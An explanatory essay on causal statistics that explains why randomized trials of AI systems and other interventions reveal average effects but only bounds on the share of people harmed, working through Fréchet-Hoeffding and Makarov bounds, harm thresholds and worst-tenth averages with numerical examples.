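# Estimating the share of users harmed when only average effects are observable

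## Why an average effect does not say how many people were harmed

A randomized trial measures the average effect of an intervention on a group of people. It does not measure the share harmed, which is the fraction of people whose outcome is worse with the intervention than it would have been without it. A trial of an AI system can show a clear average gain and still leave the share harmed very uncertain, because nobody goes through the trial both with the system and without it. Statisticians usually call this share the "fraction negatively affected" and study it in medicine, social policy and online product testing.

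The simplest case comes from Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*. A company runs an A/B test, which shows the existing version of a product (A) to a random half of its users and a new version (B) to the rest. Half of the users in each group click, so the average effect is zero. This result fits a change that affects nobody. It also fits a change that turns every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker, helping half of the users and harming the other half. Any share of harmed users between zero and half is possible too. Kallus argues that the difference matters to whoever has to decide on the change, for reasons of fairness and because users who lose out may react in ways that hurt the company later.

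### Two outcomes per person, one of them visible

In the standard terminology, each person has two potential outcomes, the result Y(1) they would have with the system and the result Y(0) they would have without it. The individual effect is the difference Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect is the mean of the individual effects over everybody.

In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) calls it the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" that nobody can observe the same person's results both with and without a treatment. In Holland's example, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic program. The school sees the child's test score at the end of that year, but never the score the same child would have earned on the standard program. Holland points out that even flicking a light switch shows that the switch controls the light only if we assume the light was not already going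 on and off by itself.

When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether the user found the right answer, every user falls into one of four groups.

| Group | Outcome without the system | Outcome with the system | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine either way | good | good | 0 |
| Badly off either way | bad | bad | 0 |
| Helped | bad | good | +1 |
| Harmed | good | bad | −1 |

The share harmed is the size of the last group. To see how it relates to the average effect, count who does well under each condition. With the system, the people who do well are those who are fine either way plus those whom it helps. Without the system, they are those who are fine either way plus those whom it would harm. Subtract the second count from the first and the people who are fine either way drop out:

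average effect = share helped − share harmed

An average gain of 10 percentage points could therefore mean that the system helps 10% of people and harms none, or that it helps 40% and harms 30%. An average effect of zero means only that the system helps as many people as it harms. Kallus gives an example where each person's two potential outcomes behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. A quarter of the population then falls in each row of the table, so the change harms one person in four even though its average effect is zero.

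This identity holds for yes-or-no outcomes. When the outcome is a score, the average also depends on how much each person gains or loses. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a treatment raises the scores of five people by 1 point and lowers the scores of five others by 0.8. The average effect is +0.1, which would normally count as a reason to treat all ten, even though the treatment makes half of them worse off.

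### What randomization recovers

If nobody can see an individual effect, it may seem odd that a trial can estimate the mean of them. It can because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The two terms on the right need not come from the same people. Random assignment makes each group a fair sample of the whole population, so the first group supplies one mean and the second supplies the other. More generally, a trial recovers the arm results, meaning the distribution of outcomes in each group taken separately. These are enough to calculate the average effect, but they don't determine the joint distribution, which describes how the two potential outcomes go together in the same people. The share harmed depends on the joint distribution because a person counts as harmed only if that same person would have a good outcome without the system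 and a bad outcome with it.

Each user has two possible outcomes, one without the system and one with it, and the trial reveals one of them at random. With enough users, the trial shows how many good outcomes there would be with the system and how many without it, but not whether the same users would have them. The same trial results are therefore compatible with different numbers of users harmed. In the A/B test, fifty of a hundred users would have a good outcome without the system, and fifty would with it. These could be the same fifty users, in which case nobody is worse off, or the other fifty, in which case fifty people are worse off.

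Counting equations shows the same thing. The sizes of the four groups in the table are unknown. A trial's two success rates give two equations, and the sizes must add up to 100%, so there are three equations for four unknowns. Enrolling more users makes the success rates more precise but doesn't add a fourth equation.

Looking at smaller groups does not solve the problem either. Researchers usually respond to a suspicious average by computing subgroup average effects, which are the average effects among people with the same recorded characteristics, such as age or prior skill. This is good practice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for trials that give some participants access to an AI system, asks researchers to choose their subgroups in advance because mean effects can mask harm to subgroups. Such an analysis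 will reveal a subgroup that loses on average, but not harm inside a subgroup that gains on average, because the helped-minus-harmed identity also applies within each subgroup.

Wu and Wang give an example with survival as the outcome. In each of two subgroups of patients, treatment raises the survival rate from 40% to 60%, an average effect of 20 percentage points. In the first subgroup, the treatment saves 20% of patients and harms none, while 40% survive either way and 40% die either way. In the second, it saves 50% and kills 30%, while 10% survive either way and 10% die either way. No trial that compares survival rates between the arms could tell the two subgroups apart. Dividing the population more finely does not solve the problem, because two people with identical records can still have different pairs of potential outcomes, as Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Path-specific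 harm decomposition*. The extra characteristics can, however, narrow the range of possible values for the share harmed.

The share of users harmed is partially identified, which is economists' term for a quantity that even unlimited data can narrow only to a range. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, treats the unseen potential outcome as a kind of missing data and begins with a more familiar kind. Researchers interview people who are homeless and want to know what share of them have a home six months later, but by then they can find only some of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that they find 80 out of every 100 and that 40 of those have a home. The missing 20 might all have homes, or none of them might, so the true share is between 40% and 60%. Interviewing ten times as many people at the start would make the estimates of those two end points more precise,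 but it would not narrow the 20-point gap between them. To narrow the gap, the researchers would have to trace more of the missing people or assume something about them.

Sharp bounds are the narrowest range consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. In the A/B test, the sharp bounds on the share of users harmed are 0% and 50%. The share cannot exceed 50% because only half of users click under A, and any share from 0% to 50% is consistent with the observed clicks. Kallus proves that the range shrinks to a single number only in degenerate cases. For practically every type of user whom the change affects, one of the two versions would have to give all users of that type the same outcome, which rarely happens in practice.

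### Harmed compared with what

Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. "The chatbot harmed this user" is incomplete until someone adds what the user would otherwise have done. Consider a person with a medical question who would guess wrong unaided, would find the right answer with a search engine, and gets a wrong answer from the chatbot. The chatbot harmed this person compared with the search engine, but made no difference compared with no help. The share of users harmed by the same system in the same population therefore depends on whether the comparison is with no AI, a search engine or the previous model.

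How many people a change harms also depends on its direction. Kallus reanalyses a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, counseling from a public agency or counseling from a private firm, and considers moves between each pair of programs. A move from private to public counseling would harm the same people that the opposite move would help.

The shares of users harmed by successive upgrades cannot be added together the way average effects can. If the second version of a model gains 3 points on the first and the third gains 2 on the second, the third gains 5 on the first. But suppose half of the users get a good outcome from the first version, a bad one from the second and a good one from the third, while the other half get bad, good and bad outcomes. Each upgrade harms half of the users, yet nobody is worse off under the third version than under the first. A developer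 who tests each release only against its predecessor therefore could not work out the share harmed since the first version, even knowing the exact share harmed at each step. Yan and colleagues use the same arithmetic to separate the harm a drug does directly from the harm it does through side effects.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends stating the comparison condition in a trial's title and main claim. It also warns that people in a control group may use AI tools anyway, since these are freely available. If they do, the "no AI" arm shows what people do on their own, which may include using a rival chatbot, and the share harmed is relative to that baseline.

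### Three figures that are easy to confuse

Reports on AI systems contain several numbers that a reader might mistake for the share harmed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chatbot answers questions about welfare benefits. Testers ask it a thousand questions and find that 8% of its answers are wrong. This is a rate of bad outputs, which is what a benchmark typically measures, and it involves no users. In a trial, 30% of the people who use the chatbot go on to file an incorrect claim. This is the share of users with a bad outcome, and it includes people who would have filed an incorrect claim anyway. The share harmed is the share of users the system made worse off, which here means those who filed an incorrect claim after using the chatbot but would have filed a correct one without it.

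The share of users made worse off cannot exceed the share with a bad outcome, which is 30% here. It can be higher or lower than the rate of bad outputs, because some users ignore a wrong answer and others misread a right one. On this measure, a wrong answer also does no harm to someone who would have made the same mistake unaided.

Yan and colleagues mention a cancer trial in which patients who received pembrolizumab with chemotherapy lived longer on average than patients who received a placebo with chemotherapy. Severe adverse events occurred in 67.2% of the first group and 65.8% of the second. The 67.2% is not the share harmed by pembrolizumab, since nearly as many patients had such an event without it. The difference of 1.4 percentage points is not a good estimate of that share either, because it is the share of patients who had a severe event only because of the drug minus the share,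 if any, who avoided one because of it. Taken at face value, the two rates are consistent with the drug making anywhere from 1.4% to 34.2% of patients worse off in this respect. The upper figure is the share who would have had no severe event on the placebo.

Even a careful count of bad outcomes thus cannot stand in for a count of people harmed. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows more generally that any definition of harm based only on what actually happened will fail to identify the harmful action in some situations.

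### Three positions on the gap

Researchers disagree about what to do when trial data do not determine a quantity. Kallus would report only the sharp bounds, since a single figure would be spurious. Others add assumptions or measurements until only one value is possible. *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (2025), for example, makes two assumptions about an additional variable, which may be an ordinary recorded characteristic of the participants. Still others would base the decision only on the outcome distributions of the two arms, ignoring how outcomes are paired within a person. Yan and colleagues cite Sarvet and Stensrud for an overview of this view.

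## The case for bounds: what totals from a trial imply

The case for reporting only the bounds, as Kallus would, is that they require nothing beyond the trial itself. Both can be calculated from the share of people who did well in each group.

Djebbari and Smith (2008), in *Heterogeneous impacts in PROGRESA*, add a political reason to Kallus's reasons for caring about the share harmed. They studied a Mexican program that paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. They say politicians prefer programs that bring small benefits to many people and harm nobody. A mean effect is enough for an analyst who assumes that the winners' gains can make up for the losers' losses, but Djebbari and Smith expect serious policy analysts to want criteria that don't rely on this assumption.

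### Where the bounds come from

The mathematics is older than the modern study of treatment effects. Wassily Hoeffding in 1940 and Maurice Fréchet in 1951 asked what the separate distributions of two variables imply about how the variables go together. For two events with probabilities u and v, the answer is that the probability of both happening lies between

max(0, u + v − 1) and min(u, v)

If 70% of households own a car and 60% own a bicycle, at least 30% must own both, since the two groups add up to 130% of households. At most 60% can own both, because only 60% own a bicycle. These limits are the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) states the theorem concisely and applies it to potential outcomes, where the two variables are the outcomes with and without treatment.

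In the 1990s economists studied this question for social programs. Heckman and Smith (1995), in *Assessing the Case for Social Experiments*, pointed out that experiments do not identify the distribution of gains from a program without further assumptions. Clements, Heckman and Smith (1994), in *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments*, had analyzed earnings and employment data on adult women from an experiment on a US job-training program. They found that if people can respond differently to the same program, such data are consistent with a wide variety of distributions of gains. The experiment does determine the distribution if everybody responds in the same way, but that assumption is little help with a yes-or-no outcome. Each individual effect can then only be −1, 0 or +1, so an average gain of 5 percentage points cannot come from everybody gaining 5 points.

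The job-training study, published as *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments* (Heckman, Smith and Clements, 1997), was an early application of the bounds and also produced the main complaint against them. Heckman, Smith and Clements concluded that people's responses to programs vary to an important degree, but that the classical inequalities are "not very informative" about how. They then added assumptions about how people decide to take part and about how strongly outcomes with and without the program are related.

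Kallus revisited the bounds in 2022 with online A/B tests in mind. He applied the Fréchet-Hoeffding limits separately to each type of user, proved that the resulting range is the narrowest possible, and developed methods for estimating its ends from a finite sample. The simplest version of the bounds can be calculated from only the totals in the two arms.

### The range from an average effect alone

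Suppose a company publishes only the average effect, t, of its system on a yes-or-no outcome. Write h for the share harmed and b for the share helped. Two facts constrain them. The average effect is the share helped minus the share harmed, so b = h + t. The two groups do not overlap, so together they cannot exceed the whole population:

h + (h + t) ≤ 1, and therefore h ≤ (1 − t)/2

At the other end, neither share can be negative. If the average effect is a loss, the system must harm at least enough people to account for it, so h is at least −t. Putting the two ends together gives

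max(0, −t) ≤ share harmed ≤ (1 − t)/2

With a gain of 5 percentage points, the share of users harmed could be anywhere from 0% to 47.5%. At the upper limit, the system harms 47.5% of users, helps 52.5% and leaves nobody unaffected. Even with a gain of 20 points, the system could harm up to 40% of users.

### The range from two success rates

Readers can infer more when a company publishes both success rates. Let p0 be the share of people who have a good outcome without the system, and p1 the share who have one with it. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, arrange the four groups of people in a table whose row and column totals come from the trial. Given those totals, any one of the four cells is enough to complete the table. Here that cell is a, the share who have a good outcome either way.

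| | Good outcome without the system | Bad outcome without the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good outcome with the system** | a (fine either way) | p1 − a (helped) | p1 |
| **Bad outcome with the system** | p0 − a (harmed) | 1 − p0 − p1 + a (badly off either way) | 1 − p1 |
| **Total** | p0 | 1 − p0 | 1 |

No cell can be negative. The two cells marked "helped" and "harmed" therefore require a to be no larger than p0 or p1, while the remaining two require it to be at least 0 and at least p0 + p1 − 1. These are the Fréchet-Hoeffding limits again. Since the share harmed is p0 − a, it is largest when a is smallest:

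max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

Everyone the system harms would do well without it and badly with it, so the upper bound on the number of people harmed is the size of the smaller of these two groups: those who do well without the system and those who do badly with it.

The lower bound on the share of users harmed is above zero only when the system lowers the success rate. If a trial shows an average gain, its totals therefore can't prove that the system harmed anyone, but they can set an upper bound on the share harmed.

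Both ends are possible. Suppose 100 users stand in a row, and the first 50 would succeed without the system, while 55 would succeed with it. If those 55 are the first 55 users, nobody is worse off. If they are the last 55, the first 45 users fail with the system but would have succeeded without it. The totals for the two arms are the same in both cases. Statisticians call the first arrangement comonotone, because it keeps users' rank order, and the second countermonotone, because it reverses that order.

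| Per 100 users | 50% to 55%, least harm | 50% to 55%, most harm | 90% to 95%, least harm | 90% to 95%, most harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine either way | 50 | 5 | 90 | 85 |
| Badly off either way | 45 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Helped | 5 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Harmed | 0 | 45 | 0 | 5 |

Every whole number between the two bounds is also possible. If one user whom the system harms and one whom it helps swapped the outcomes they would have with the system, the first would be fine either way and the second badly off either way, but the trial's totals would not change. Each swap lowers the number harmed by one, so repeated swaps take it from 45 down to 0 through every value between.

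The maximum share of users harmed can therefore differ widely for the same gain of 5 points. If only the gain is published, the share harmed could be as high as 47.5%. Success rates of 50% without the system and 55% with it lower this limit slightly, to 45%. Rates of 90% and 95% lower it to 5%, because only 5% of users fail with the system. Rates of 5% and 10% also give a limit of 5%, because only 5% of users would succeed without the system. An evaluator who publishes only the difference between the two rates discards this information, although reporting both takes no extra effort.

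These figures are exact only if the success rates are. In a trial with 500 users per group, a success rate of 95% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so the 5% limit also has a margin of error. A careful report would give a confidence interval for each end of the range.

### Rare bad outcomes

Many of the outcomes people worry about with AI systems are serious and uncommon. Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.2% of people would make a ruinous financial mistake in a given year without a chatbot and 0.3% would with one. The success rates are 99.8% and 99.7%, so the formula gives a share harmed of between 0.1% and 0.3%. Among 100 million users, that is 100,000 to 300,000 people.

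At the lower end, the 200,000 people who would have made such a mistake anyway still make one, and the chatbot causes another 100,000 people to make one. At the upper end, the chatbot prevents all 200,000 of those mistakes but causes 300,000 other people to make one. The net increase is 100,000 in both cases. A company that reported this increase as the number of people harmed would be giving the smallest figure consistent with its data.

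Here the two rates narrow the range far more than the difference between them does. With only an average loss of 0.1 percentage points to go on, the number of users harmed could be anywhere from 100,000 to just over 50 million. The two rates also show that at least 99.5% of users would fare the same with or without the chatbot, since at most 0.2% can be better off with it and at most 0.3% worse off.

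The number of people harmed is also uncertain when the average improves. If the chatbot instead lowered the rate of ruinous mistakes from 0.3% to 0.2%, its maker could truthfully say it had cut them by a third. The chatbot might still have led as many as 200,000 people into mistakes they would not otherwise have made, while saving 300,000 others.

For common bad outcomes, such as the severe adverse events in the pembrolizumab trial, the range is much wider in percentage points. Rare outcomes, however, can only be measured in a large trial. By a standard calculation, detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.3% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 39,000 users in each group. A trial with 1,000 per group would produce two or three such mistakes in each and could not reliably show whether the rate had risen or fallen.

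### When the range closes to a single number

Subtracting the lower end of the range from the upper end gives its width, which simplifies to the smallest of four numbers:

width = min(p0, 1 − p0, p1, 1 − p1)

The width is thus the frequency of the rarest result in either arm. It is 45 points for success rates of 50% and 55%, and 5 points for rates of 90% and 95%. It is zero only if everybody in one of the arms has the same outcome. For instance, if nobody can do a task without the system, the system cannot cause anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, so the share harmed is zero. If a company withdraws a feature and nobody can do the task any longer, the share harmed is the share who could do it before.

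Kallus's identifiability theorem applies the same condition to each type of user separately, so the arm in which outcomes do not vary can differ between types. Beginners might always fail without the system, while experts always succeed with it. For the condition to hold, a user's records would have to predict the outcome perfectly in at least one arm. Real records hardly ever do, because people with the same age, training and test scores still differ in how they phrase a question, how carefully they read the answer and how lucky they are.

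New results on the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds do not remove this limit for an ordinary randomized trial. Tabri (2026), in *Sharp Fréchet-Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation*, shows that incomplete records can narrow the range when population totals are available from another source. In one example, the largest possible share of families in the bottom fifth of incomes in all three generations falls from 20% to 11.25%, even though no record contains two incomes from the same family. The range narrows because the records are not representative of the population. In a randomized trial with every outcome recorded, each arm is representative, so Tabri's formulas give the classical range.

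Predicting the effect on one particular user is harder still. Zhang and Richardson consider prediction intervals for the individual effect, where a 95% interval must contain the effects for at least 95% of people, whichever joint distribution is true. If both success rates lie between 5% and 95%, the only valid interval runs from −1 to +1, which covers harm, no effect and benefit, however large the trial is. With rates of 90% and 94%, for instance, a developer could say that the system harms at most 6% of users, but could not tell a given user with 95% confidence that it would not harm them.

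### Whether a wide range is worth reporting

Djebbari and Smith later made the same complaint as Heckman and colleagues. In the Mexican school program, about six in ten boys aged 8 to 11 attended school in each group. Djebbari and Smith calculate that the program could have brought between 2% and 40% of boys this age into school, and could have kept out anywhere from practically none to 38%. They call the bounds "not very informative" here. A reader may reasonably ask why anyone should report a range that excludes so little.

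Bounds can show which reassurances the data do not support. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (2026) reanalyses a trial in which 500 stroke patients received either usual care alone or usual care plus treatment through an artery. The added treatment increased the share of patients reaching every level of the outcome scale. Without further assumptions, however, the share who were no worse off with it could be as low as 37.8%, so it might have harmed up to 62.2%. The share who benefited lies between 15.5% and 79%. The trial is good evidence that the treatment improves outcomes overall. Many readers would also conclude that it rarely harms anyone, but that belief has to rest on something else, such as medical knowledge of how the treatment works.

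Wide bounds can also rule out a claim that somebody holds. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) examines a trial that required some pawnshop borrowers to repay on a structured schedule. The upper bound on the share of borrowers for whom the requirement raises costs is 72% (95% confidence interval, 69% to 75%). This means that at least 28% would save money, more than double the share who choose such a contract when they have the option. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the low demand that few borrowers stand to gain, and this conclusion requires no assumption about which borrowers would gain.

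The Mexican figures are still useful because they imply that at least 21% of the younger boys would attend school with or without the program, while the minimum for boys of secondary-school age is zero. Djebbari and Smith note that this fits an existing proposal to shift the payments toward older children, since many younger ones would go to school anyway.

A more serious difficulty is that the top of the range is often unlikely. If 50% of users succeed without the system and 55% succeed with it, 45% can be harmed only if no user would fail both ways. In most tasks, some people struggle whatever help they have. Djebbari and Smith consider the fully reversed ordering, in which those who do best with a program would do worst without it, to have little relevance to reality. They are probably right about most programs, and a report should not present the upper end as a forecast. But ruling out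 the extreme case does not show how far below it the true share is. For 30% to be harmed, only 15% of users would have to fail either way, and the trial totals are as consistent with 30% harmed as with 45%.

The range is also a poor way to compare the dangers of two systems, because its upper end depends on how common success is. A system that changes nothing for anybody, tested on a task at which half of people succeed, has a range of 0% to 50%. A system that harms 20% of users and helps 25%, raising the success rate from 50% to 55%, has a range of 0% to 45%. A buyer who chose the system with the lower maximum would therefore choose the more harmful one.

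## Bounds when the outcome is a score

Many evaluations record a score instead of a success or failure, such as marks on a test, points on a symptom scale or minutes spent on a task. The trial then shows the distribution of scores in each arm, which is much more information than two success rates, but not the joint distribution of the scores each person would get in the two arms. The range for the share harmed is often wider than for a yes-or-no outcome, because even a tiny loss counts as harm.

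We assume that higher scores are better. When lower scores are better, as with symptoms or time taken, we multiply every score by −1.

### From pass marks to the whole scale

The bounds for scores follow from the bounds for success rates. Suppose 30% of students would score 60 or lower on a test without an AI tutor, and 40% would with it. If the pass mark were just above 60, the tutor would lower the pass rate from 70% to 60%. At least 10% of students would therefore pass without the tutor but fail with it, so their scores would be lower with it. The same reasoning holds for any pass mark, so the largest fall in the pass rate across all pass marks is a lower bound on the share harmed.

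Suppose the tutor also raises the share of students who score above 80 from 15% to 30%. At least 15% of students must score higher with the tutor, so at most 85% could score lower. If these are the largest gaps between the two arms, the share harmed is between 10% and 85%.

To write this as a formula, let F1(y) be the share of people who would score y or lower with the system, and F0(y) the share who would without it. These are the cumulative distributions of the two arms. Yan and colleagues give the bounds in terms of harm:

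max over y of [F1(y) − F0(y)] ≤ share harmed ≤ 1 − max over y of [F0(y) − F1(y)]

Neither maximum can be negative, since both distributions are zero below the lowest score.

Statisticians call these the Makarov bounds. Andrei Kolmogorov had asked what the separate distributions of two variables imply about the distribution of their sum, and Makarov (1981) published the answer in *Inequalities for a distribution function of a sum of two random variables*. His result also covers individual effects, because subtracting an outcome is the same as adding its negative. In *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*, Fan and Park (2010) applied the bounds to randomized trials and developed methods for estimating them from samples.

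Unlike success rates, scores can sometimes prove harm even when the average improves. If the tutor raises the average mark but also increases the share of students with low marks by 10 percentage points, it harms at least 10% of students.

In practice the range tends to be wide. For example, *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* puts the lower bound on the share of pawnshop borrowers who would save money under structured repayment at 28% and the upper bound at 96%.

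### An average gain of 0.3 standard deviations

Suppose scores are normally distributed in both arms, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 without the system and 0.3 with it. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, then F0(y) = Φ(y) and F1(y) = Φ(y − 0.3).

The lower bound is zero. The system moves the whole curve to the right, so F1(y) is smaller than F0(y) at every score, and everyone could be gaining 0.3.

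For the upper bound, the gap F0(y) − F1(y) is largest halfway between the two means, at y = 0.15:

Φ(0.15) − Φ(−0.15) = 0.5596 − 0.4404 = 0.1192

share harmed ≤ 1 − 0.1192 = 0.8808

The system could therefore make about 88% of people worse off. The two distributions establish only that it makes at least 12% better off.

As many as 88% of people can lose even when the average rises and the distribution improves at every level. To see how, rank 100 people by their score without the system. Suppose the system would move the 12 lowest into the top 12 places and push each of the other 88 down 12 places. The score at each place is 0.3 standard deviations higher with the system than without it. But scores 12 places apart differ by slightly more than 0.3 in the middle of the ranking, where scores are closest together, and by more towards the ends, so the drop outweighs the increase for all 88. On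 average, those 88 lose about 0.15 standard deviations each and the other 12 gain about 3.6 each, which leaves an overall average gain of 0.3.

The range is so wide because a few large gains can offset many small losses. This cannot happen with a yes-or-no outcome, because each person the system helps gains exactly as much as each person it harms loses. Fan and Park also point out that the extremes of the range for scores, unlike those for yes-or-no outcomes, do not come from keeping or reversing everyone's rank. A complete reversal, which produces the most harm when the outcome is yes or no, would harm only 44% of people here.

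A larger average gain does little to lower the upper bound on the share of users harmed. For two normal distributions with equal spread and a gain of g standard deviations, the bound is 2Φ(−g/2). It is still 69% for a gain of 0.8 and falls to 5% only when the gain reaches about 3.9. Zhang and Richardson similarly conclude that a valid prediction interval for one person's effect can exclude zero only in "highly extreme cases".

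### How large a loss counts as harm

The 88% figure includes people whose losses are too small for anyone to notice. In the arrangement that produces it, about two thirds of all the people lose less than a fifth of a standard deviation. An evaluator can exclude such losses by setting a harm threshold, the smallest loss that counts as harm.

If c is the threshold, a person counts as harmed when their score with the system is at least c below their score without it. This amounts to subtracting c from every score without the system and asking who still does worse with it. The bounds become

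max over y of [F1(y) − F0(y + c)] ≤ share losing at least c ≤ 1 − max over y of [F0(y + c) − F1(y)]

with zero in place of either maximum if it is negative. For a threshold of 0.5 standard deviations, the two curves are now 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 apart, and the largest gap is again halfway between their centers:

Φ(0.4) − Φ(−0.4) = 0.6554 − 0.3446 = 0.3108

share losing at least 0.5 ≤ 1 − 0.3108 = 0.6892

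So up to about 69% of people could lose half a standard deviation or more. The same calculation gives these upper bounds for other thresholds. The lower bound is zero in every row.

| Smallest loss that counts (standard deviations) | Largest possible share harmed |
|---|---|
| Any loss | 88% |
| 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 25% |

Evaluators should choose the threshold before they analyze the data, because the same trial can support very different claims at different thresholds. By picking the row that suited them, a developer could correctly report that the system seriously harms at most a quarter of users, and a critic could correctly report that it may harm nearly nine in ten. Evaluators should instead base the threshold on the smallest change that users notice, or on one that would alter a decision about them, such as whether they pass a course.

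The rows of the table also come from different worst cases. In the arrangement that harms 88 people out of 100, only about 7 lose half a standard deviation or more. For 69 people to lose that much, the 31 lowest would have to move to the top, and then only those 69 would lose anything. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) describes the Makarov bounds as "pointwise sharp", meaning that each is the best possible at its own threshold, but in general no joint distribution reaches all of them together. Combining the rows into one population, in which 88% lose something and 69% lose at least half a standard deviation, therefore overstates the harm that the data permit.

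### Scales with only a few points

The formulas above assume scores so finely graded that a person hardly ever has the same score with and without the system. Many evaluations use coarse scales, such as a rating from 0 to 2, where such ties can easily occur. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2024) shows that Fan and Park's formula remains valid in this case but may give a wider range than necessary.

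Their example has the following arm results.

| Score | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% |

For every score y, the share of people scoring y or lower is at least as high with the treatment as without it. F0(y) − F1(y) is therefore never above zero, and the simple formula allows the share harmed to be as high as 100%. But 30% of people would score 0, the lowest possible score, without the treatment. The treatment cannot lower their scores, so at most 70% of people can be harmed. The correct range for the share harmed is 40% to 70%.

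The same problem can affect the lower bound when the threshold is a whole number of points. Fan and Park's formula gives zero as the smallest possible share of people who lose 2 points. But 50% would score 2 without the treatment and 70% would score 0 with it, so at least 20% must be in both groups and lose 2 points.

Kallus gives a version of the bounds that works for any kind of score. For the share of people with any loss, the corrected upper bound replaces F1(y) with the share who would score strictly below y with the system. For success rates of 50% and 55%, the corrected formula gives the familiar maximum of 45%, while the uncorrected one gives 95%.

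### What means and standard deviations add

Published reports often give only a mean and a standard deviation for each arm. To calculate the Makarov bounds from these, the reader must also assume a shape for the distributions, as in the normal example. Even without that assumption, the standard deviations limit how much the individual effects can vary.

Let σ0 and σ1 be the standard deviations without and with the system, and let ρ be the correlation between a person's two potential outcomes. Then

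variance of individual effects = σ0² + σ1² − 2ρσ0σ1

A trial provides every term except ρ, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The right-hand side equals (σ1 − σ0)² at ρ = 1 and (σ1 + σ0)² at ρ = −1. The standard deviation of the individual effects therefore lies between the absolute difference and the sum of the two arms' standard deviations.

If test marks have a standard deviation of 10 without a tutor and 12 with one, the standard deviation of the individual effects is between 2 and 22 marks. Because the smallest possible value is above zero, the tutor does not affect everyone equally. Heckman and colleagues used this minimum to test whether a program has the same effect on everybody.

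Effects can vary widely across users even when the two arms have equal standard deviations. In the normal example both are 1, so the individual effects could have a standard deviation of anything from 0 to 2. It is 0 if everyone gains 0.3, and 2 if the system reverses everyone's rank, so that people who would have scored near the top score near the bottom. Each arm has the same distribution of scores in both cases. A report therefore cannot conclude that the system affected users similarly because the spread of scores did not change.

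Unequal standard deviations do not prove that anyone lost, either. Suppose the average gain in the tutor example is 3 marks. If half of the students gained 1 mark and half gained 5, the individual effects would have a standard deviation of 2 and nobody would be harmed.

Knowing the full distributions can tighten the bounds that means and standard deviations give. Suppose that scores are normal, the average gain is again 0.3, and the standard deviation rises from 1 without the system to 1.5 with it. About 11.5% of people would then score below −1.5 with the system, compared with 6.7% without it, so the system must harm at least 4.8% of people. The upper bound can tighten too. In the original example with equal spreads, the means and standard deviations alone limit the share harmed only to about 98%, by Cantelli's inequality, but if the distributions are known to be normal, the limit falls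 to 88%. An evaluator who publishes the cumulative distribution for each arm lets readers calculate these bounds without assuming a shape.

### The worst-affected tenth

*Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) considers the average effect on the worst-affected tenth of people, or on any other fraction α. This average measures how badly those people fare, which the share harmed does not, even with a threshold. It is called conditional value at risk, a term from finance for the average result in the worst cases.

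For a finely graded score, it is the mean of the individual effects that fall in the lowest tenth. The general definition, which also handles ties, is

CVaR(α) = max over b of { b + (1/α) × E[min(effect − b, 0)] }

The maximum occurs when b is the effect that separates the worst-affected fraction α from everybody else.

A trial cannot directly measure the average effect on the worst-affected tenth of users. It can compare the lowest tenth of scores in each arm, but the same people need not score lowest under both conditions. In Kallus's example, scores under the two conditions are jointly normal with equal spread. The average effect on the worst-affected tenth is then the overall average effect minus 1.75 times the standard deviation of the individual effects. The trial cannot determine that standard deviation, so if the average gain is 0.3 standard deviations of the score, the effect on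 this tenth could be anything from a gain of 0.3 to a loss of 3.2.

The loss of 3.2 comes from a complete reversal of ranks, which harms only 44% of people. The arrangement that harms 88% causes much smaller losses for those it harms most. An evaluator who wants to guard against both widespread and severe harm therefore has to consider two worst cases.

Subgroup average effects can lower the upper bound on the average effect among the worst-affected users. Suppose a tutor's users fall into ten equally large groups, and nine groups gain 5 marks on average while the tenth loses 2. The overall average is a gain of 4.3 marks. The worst-affected tenth of all users must lose at least 2 marks on average, because the losing group is itself a tenth of users and the worst-affected tenth must do at least as badly. Kallus proves more generally that the average effect on the worst-affected fraction of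 people is no higher than the average obtained by filling the same fraction from the subgroups with the lowest average effects. In a study of a hypothetical change to job-search counseling in France, this bound was enough to show that a small average benefit came with losses for a substantial part of the population.

Some students can lose marks even when their subgroup gains on average, so limiting how large the losses could be requires an assumption about how much effects vary within groups. For instance, if no student's effect is more than 3 marks below their group's average effect, the worst-affected tenth in the example loses at most 5 marks on average.

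When the outcome is yes or no, the average effect, t, and the share harmed, h, completely determine this measure. If people are ordered from worst affected to best affected, those the system harms come first, with an effect of −1, followed by those it leaves unchanged and those it helps, with an effect of +1.

- If the fraction α includes only people whom the system harms, their average effect is −1.
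- If it also includes people whom the system leaves unchanged, the average is −h/α.
- If it reaches the people whom the system helps, everyone left out has an effect of +1. The total effect within the fraction is then t − (1 − α), and dividing by α gives 1 − (1 − t)/α.

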